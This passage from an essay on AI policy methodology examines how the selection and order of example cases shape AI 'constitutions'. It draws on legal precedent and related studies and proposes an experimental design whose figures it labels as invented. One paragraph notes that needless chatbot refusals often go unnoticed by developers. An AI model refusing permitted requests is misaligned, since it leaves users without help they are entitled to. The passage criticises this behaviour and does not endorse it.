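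In an experiment by Cass Sunstein and colleagues, also described in Rachlinski's article, people set punitive damages, which are meant to punish the wrongdoer, in a case of fraud and a case of physical injury. They set higher damages for the fraud when they saw only one case, but higher damages for the injury when they saw both, probably because the comparison reminded them that they considered physical harm worse. OpenAI's participants compared several answers to the same prompt, but they did not weigh one prompt against another. A team that wants to know which of two principles matters more could show people a case involving each one side by side.

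### Can later cases correct early ones?

Another defence of case-based rules is that they improve with use. In a small example from PolicyCraft, one group's rule allowed students to brainstorm with AI as long as the ideas ultimately came from the students. Another student then added a case that the rule seemed to forbid but most of the group thought it should allow. The website flagged the conflict, someone revised the rule, and after further changes it won majority support.

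One of Schauer's three doubts about this kind of correction is that some rules change too easily. A rule that is right in 99% of cases is usually a good rule, but people who see only the other 1% will want to rewrite it. PolicyCraft makes this mistake more likely because it flags every case in which the rule and the majority disagree, however rare that kind of case is. Displaying how many cases the rule already handles well would help, as Sherwin's judges learn this when they look up precedents.

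Other rules are hard to change because later courts have to follow precedents even when they disagree with them, and may have built further rules on them. Courts also never revisit some mistakes, because when a bad rule is clear, the side it favours will almost certainly win, so the other side has little reason to sue. Courts then mostly hear disputes where it is unclear how the rule applies, and rarely get a chance to reconsider its core.

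Rachlinski is more optimistic about the system as a whole. Appeal judges are further from the emotions of a trial, and courts in different states can try different rules for the same problem. Lawyers and later judges can then compare the results, and misguided decisions gradually lose influence. The US Supreme Court lacks these safeguards because no higher court reviews its decisions and no parallel court decides the same constitutional questions. A developer with a single constitution for all its models is in a similar position, unless it tests rival versions or learns from other developers' documents.

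Schauer's own remedy is for a court to wait, deciding the first few cases on narrow grounds and announcing a general rule only after it has seen more. But Schauer warns that people may still interpret the later cases in light of the first, an order effect that waiting would not entirely remove.

### How far the comparison with courts goes

Caputo compares language models themselves to judges, with training data as their precedent. When precedent supports several answers equally well, a judge chooses between them by appealing to justice, policy or principle. Developers try to give models values that can guide the same kind of choice.

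If this is right, Schauer's worry also applies to AI policy, but less strongly. A developer can choose its cases rather than having to take the disputes people bring, as a court does. It can also change past verdicts without wronging anyone who relied on them, so it can reopen all its cases at once, as reflective equilibrium requires. In most exercises nobody is waiting for a decision, so there is less pressure to fit the rule to one person.

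The same pressure arises when a chatbot has just harmed someone and the developer has to respond in public. The case is vivid and the victim deserves sympathy, so a rule written that week may fit the incident better than the millions of ordinary conversations it will also govern. The developer could fix the immediate problem with a narrow instruction, then look for similar conversations, including some in which the proposed rule would do harm, before settling on a general principle.

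It would have to search actively for those conversations. OpenAI has said that it plans to keep adding cases from real use to the set on which it tests its models, but it has to learn of them first. A dangerous answer may lead to a complaint or a news story, but a person who meets a needless refusal may just close the window, and then nobody who could change the rule sees the case that could have corrected it.

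## How to measure the effect of case choice and order

The most direct way to measure the effect of the cases is to distil principles many times, changing only the cases or only their order, and compare the results. No published study appears to have done this for principles of AI behaviour while separating both effects from chance, though several have done part of it.

### The nearest studies

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, had a language model write a rubric, a structured list of criteria for judging answers, from about 70 preference pairs. To check the procedure's stability, they ran all of it five times on different subsets of a human-labelled dataset. The five rubrics differed, but models that used them to judge answers were about equally accurate. On one test, accuracy averaged 82.15% with a standard deviation of 0.35 points. The random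 seed changed along with the subset, so differences between the runs can't be attributed to the choice of cases alone. They did not test the effect of order.

Equally accurate rubrics can also disagree. Two rubrics that are each right in 82% of cases could give different verdicts in up to 36% of all cases if they err on different ones. Some of the stability must also come from the judging model, which scored 75.6% on the same test without a rubric. On another test the rubrics raised its score only from 93.0% to 93.8%, so they had little opportunity to make a difference.

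*TopicGPT* (2023) shows how much results can disagree even when their accuracy is similar, although it concerns topics rather than principles. GPT-4 read a sample of legislative bills and drew up a list of topics, and a smaller model then assigned a topic to each of 15,242 other bills. The researchers repeated this with the same sample, the same sample in a shuffled order, and a new sample. In the table, 1 means a perfect match.

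| Setting | Topics found | Match with human labels | Match with original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 79 | 0.57 | – |
| Same sample, same order | 79 | – | 0.95 |
| Same sample, shuffled | 118 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| New sample | 73 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Shuffling the bills changed the result almost as much as replacing them. Since a new sample also comes in a new order, order might account for most of the difference in the last row. But the researchers tried each change only once. They had also set the models to be as predictable as possible, so reruns at ordinary settings would probably have differed more.

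Task order had a large effect in a study of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 812 website tasks and write down lessons for later tasks. With one method, the agents completed 56.3% of the tasks in the benchmark's usual order, but 49.8% and 50.7% in two random orders. Agents that wrote no lessons completed 54.8%. The usual order begins with easier tasks, which may have helped the agents learn, but two random orders are too few to establish that.

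Ye and colleagues scored the agents on the same tasks they were learning from. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead froze a copy of an agent's notes after each update and tested it on held-out episodes. A study of constitutions should do the same, so that the test measures the finished principles rather than the process of writing them.

*TRACE* (2026) presents five principles for research done with AI, based on 2,139 actions collected from published papers. To check whether the selection of papers affected the principles, the researchers kept only the papers from fourteen outlets. Each principle's share of the actions changed by at most 3.7 percentage points. However, the smaller set still contained 80% of the actions, and the researchers kept the groups they had formed from the full set. The check could therefore have shown that a principle had lost support,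 but it could not have produced a new one.

### A design with 150 constitutions

A team could first hold out 200 cases for testing. It would then draw 10 random samples of 50 cases from a separate pool of 500 with fixed verdicts, put each sample in 5 random orders, and distil a constitution 3 times from each order, for a total of 150 constitutions. One model would apply every constitution to the 200 held-out cases, and the team would count how often two constitutions lead to different verdicts.

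Each run has to start afresh, as in *EASE* (2026), where an agent works through the same 120 tasks in six orders and begins each time with an empty store of skills. The same model should also distil the principles in every run. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) had Claude distil each type of rulebook for rewording robots' instructions three times, because the process is partly random, but used one Claude model for the first rulebook of each type and another for the other two. It found no sign that this affected performance, though with only three rulebooks of each type, a difference between models would be hard to tell from chance.

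Shuffling cases is only fair if their order carries no information. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a test of models' predictions under 50 random orders of earlier trials. The predictions should stay the same when the trials are independent, but not when each offer depends on the participant's previous answer. Similarly, a team that shuffles cases should keep those from one conversation together and in their original order.

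The figures in the next table are invented. The team also ran the judging model twice on the held-out cases with each constitution, to measure how often its judgments differ between runs.

| What is compared | Number of pairs | Different verdicts | Increase over previous row | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same constitution, judged twice | 150 | 5% | 5 points | judging |
| Same sample and order, different run | 150 | 8% | 3 points | distilling |
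| Same sample, different order | 900 | 11% | 3 points | order |
| Different samples | 10,125 | 20% | 9 points | selection |

Run-to-run variation in judging and distilling accounts for 8 of the 20 points, order for 3 and selection for 9. The subtraction works because each row introduces another source of variation, the variances add up, and the chance that two independent yes-or-no verdicts differ is twice the variance of a single verdict. If a proportion p of constitutions lead to a yes, that chance is 2p(1 − p).

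The 10,125 pairs in the last row come from only ten samples, so the estimate for selection is much less certain than the number of pairs suggests. The team could leave out one sample at a time and see how much the 9-point figure changes. If it changes a lot, the team needs more samples, and extra runs of the existing ones would not help much.

The cost is modest with cheap models. Clifford and colleagues used about 11,000 model calls to extract and test one constitution with the original version of ICAI, which cost roughly $8, judging by their total bill. At that rate, 150 constitutions would cost about $1,200. The strongest models would cost far more, but samples of 50 cases would need fewer calls than the 520 to 800 training pairs Clifford and colleagues used.

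### Why repeated runs are the baseline

In the invented example, constitutions distilled from two different case orders show 11% disagreement, but repeated runs show that 8 of those 11 points would have appeared even if the order had stayed the same. A team that distilled only one constitution from each order might attribute all 11 points to order.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports figures for this kind of noise. A model wrote rubrics for judging changes to software, and another model used them to score each change from 0 to 1. When the researchers scored the same changes repeatedly with one rubric, the standard deviation was 0.020. When they generated a new rubric three times from the same task, it was 0.081, about four times as large. As with *TopicGPT*, overall performance was much more stable than the individual judgments, and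 the rubrics were about equally good at telling successful changes from failed ones.

Using only a few runs can understate the noise. When Ye and colleagues increased the number of runs from three to six, the standard deviation of one method's success rate on shopping tasks rose from 1.3 to 2.5 points. Three runs per order are more acceptable in the 150-constitution design because the team averages over 50 groups of three. Li and colleagues used ten sets of examples in ten orders, which is a good model for the rest of the design, but they did not report repeated runs of the same prompt. Some of the variation they attributed to order and selection could therefore be chance.

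### Why compare verdicts

Wording can make two constitutions seem more or less alike than they are. "Do not reveal personal data" and "protect people's privacy" sound similar, but only the second might require a chatbot to warn someone about a leak. Two constitutions with no phrases in common could also lead to the same verdict in every case. Comparing verdicts avoids both problems, as long as the same model applies every constitution.

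If the held-out cases are all easy, any two constitutions will look alike. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that two statistical models trained on the same data from different random starting points may agree on typical cases and disagree wildly on unusual ones. The held-out set should therefore include rare cases and conflicts between principles, and the team should report results for each type separately. The judging model should also decide every case without a constitution. If its verdict on a case is the same with no constitution as with each of the 150 constitutions, the case provides little information about the principles.

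Besides verdicts, a team could record which topics each constitution mentions, because people also read constitutions to find out what a developer has promised. A missing promise about privacy matters to them even if the model protects privacy anyway.

### Testing whether the shift is predictable

Splitting the disagreement shows how much constitutions vary, but not whether the direction of that variation was predictable. To test that, the team has to write down a prediction before distilling any constitutions, then overload some samples with one type of case.

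Suppose the team predicts that extra privacy cases will make constitutions favour privacy over safety. It prepares ten pairs of samples. The two samples in each pair share 30 cases, and the remaining 20 are simple privacy cases in one sample and a random mixture in the other. The team distils several constitutions from each sample and applies them to held-out cases in which privacy conflicts with someone's safety. If the extra cases made no difference, the constitutions from the privacy-heavy sample would be equally likely to favour privacy more or less than those from the other sample. They would favour it more in at least nine of the ten pairs only about 1% of the time.

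A second test should overload the samples with safety cases, and the predicted result is the opposite shift. If both kinds of overloading make the constitutions favour privacy, something else is responsible, such as the simplicity of the added cases.

To test order, the team could keep the same 50 cases and put the 20 privacy cases either first or last. The right prediction depends on the procedure, such as whether the drafters redraft as they read or only at the end. Making the prediction in advance guards against mistaking a chance pattern for a real effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted their largest figures on double effect in advance.

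Even a predictable shift may be reasonable, since the extra cases might contain real information about people's values. The team can test for error by writing a constitution itself, labelling the pool according to it and checking whether the distilled constitutions recover it. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) uses simulated data in this way to distinguish methods that keep finding the same topics from methods that find the right ones. Such a test is limited because verdicts made from a written constitution will probably be tidier than people's.

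### Sampling by type of case

If a type of case makes up 10% of the pool, a random sample of 50 will usually contain between one and nine cases of that type. If only ten cases in a pool of 500 belong to a type, about 35% of such samples will contain none of them. Stratified sampling, which draws a fixed number from each type, removes this variation.

No published study appears to have tested stratified sampling on constitutions, so the argument for it rests on arithmetic. Stratified sampling requires agreeing on a list of types and labeling all 500 cases. The team must also decide whether each type's share should reflect how often it occurs or how much it matters, and that decision will influence the principles. Stratifying does not address the effect of case order, and it cannot supply a type of case that nobody collected.

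### Random orders and pooled results

Using a single random order prevents anyone from arranging the cases to suit a conclusion, but that order can still skew the results by chance. Pooling results from several orders reduces this risk. Ten examples have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) describes taking a majority vote over some of them.

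Using more cases is not a reliable substitute for testing several orders. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested five random orders of each set of examples. With more examples, order mattered less for classification tasks but more for reasoning tasks. It is unclear whether drafting a constitution is more like classification or reasoning.

Pooling five orders takes about five times as much work as using one. If the five constitutions decide by majority vote, outsiders have no single text to read, and merging them into one adds another step at which order could matter. In the invented example, pooling would reduce the 11 points from order and run-to-run variation, but it is unlikely to remove the 9 points from selection, because every order contains the same cases.

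Pooling people's answers across orders can produce a verdict that neither order supports. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, the order reversed the majority verdict on Switch, but the two groups together split 25 to 25. A team that reported only the total would conclude that people were divided and miss the order effect, so it should also publish the results for each order. Telling people to reflect takes less effort than pooling, but it did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study.

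### Keeping principles that recur

A team could distil a constitution from each of ten samples and keep only the principles that appear in at least eight of the constitutions. This should remove accidental principles, such as the one about hot sauce. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) describes a related filter that checks each proposed criterion against every sampled item in a user's history. At its strictest setting, the filter keeps only the criteria that hold for every item.

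The team has to recognise when differently worded principles mean the same thing. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) dealt with this problem in a model's descriptions of patterns in other models' reasoning. Five runs produced 93 descriptions, which software grouped into 17 clusters and the researchers then checked by hand. How strictly a team groups similar principles will partly determine which ones seem to recur.

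Principles about rare concerns are likely to fail this rule. Suppose a principle depends on a type of case that occurs ten times in the pool of 500. Even if the model proposed the principle whenever a sample contained one of those cases, it would appear in eight or more of ten samples only about 27% of the time. Recurrence also cannot correct a gap in the whole pool, because all ten samples would share it.

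### Reserving places for rare but grave cases

Many automated procedures rely heavily on frequency. *PReMISE* (2026), for example, ranks criteria partly by how many criteria from individual examples they capture, which favours common kinds of case. *TopicGPT* lost the topic "Culture", which applied to only 23 of 32,661 bills, when it merged and removed topics. The researchers advise users to try different cut-offs so that they don't lose topics that matter to them.

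The team could reserve places for grave cases instead of lowering the cut-off for every principle. For example, it could guarantee three cases about suicide in every sample of 50 and exempt any principle drawn from them from the coverage rule. Nobody appears to have tested this on constitutions either. Reserving places leaves fewer for ordinary cases, and someone has to decide which cases count as grave, preferably before seeing which principles would otherwise disappear.

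Reserved cases can also make a rare situation seem common, which might make the constitution too cautious in everyday conversations. The team could limit this by telling the drafters how often each type occurs. It should also collect more verdicts on each reserved case than on each of the others, because a principle drawn from reserved cases rests on so few of them.
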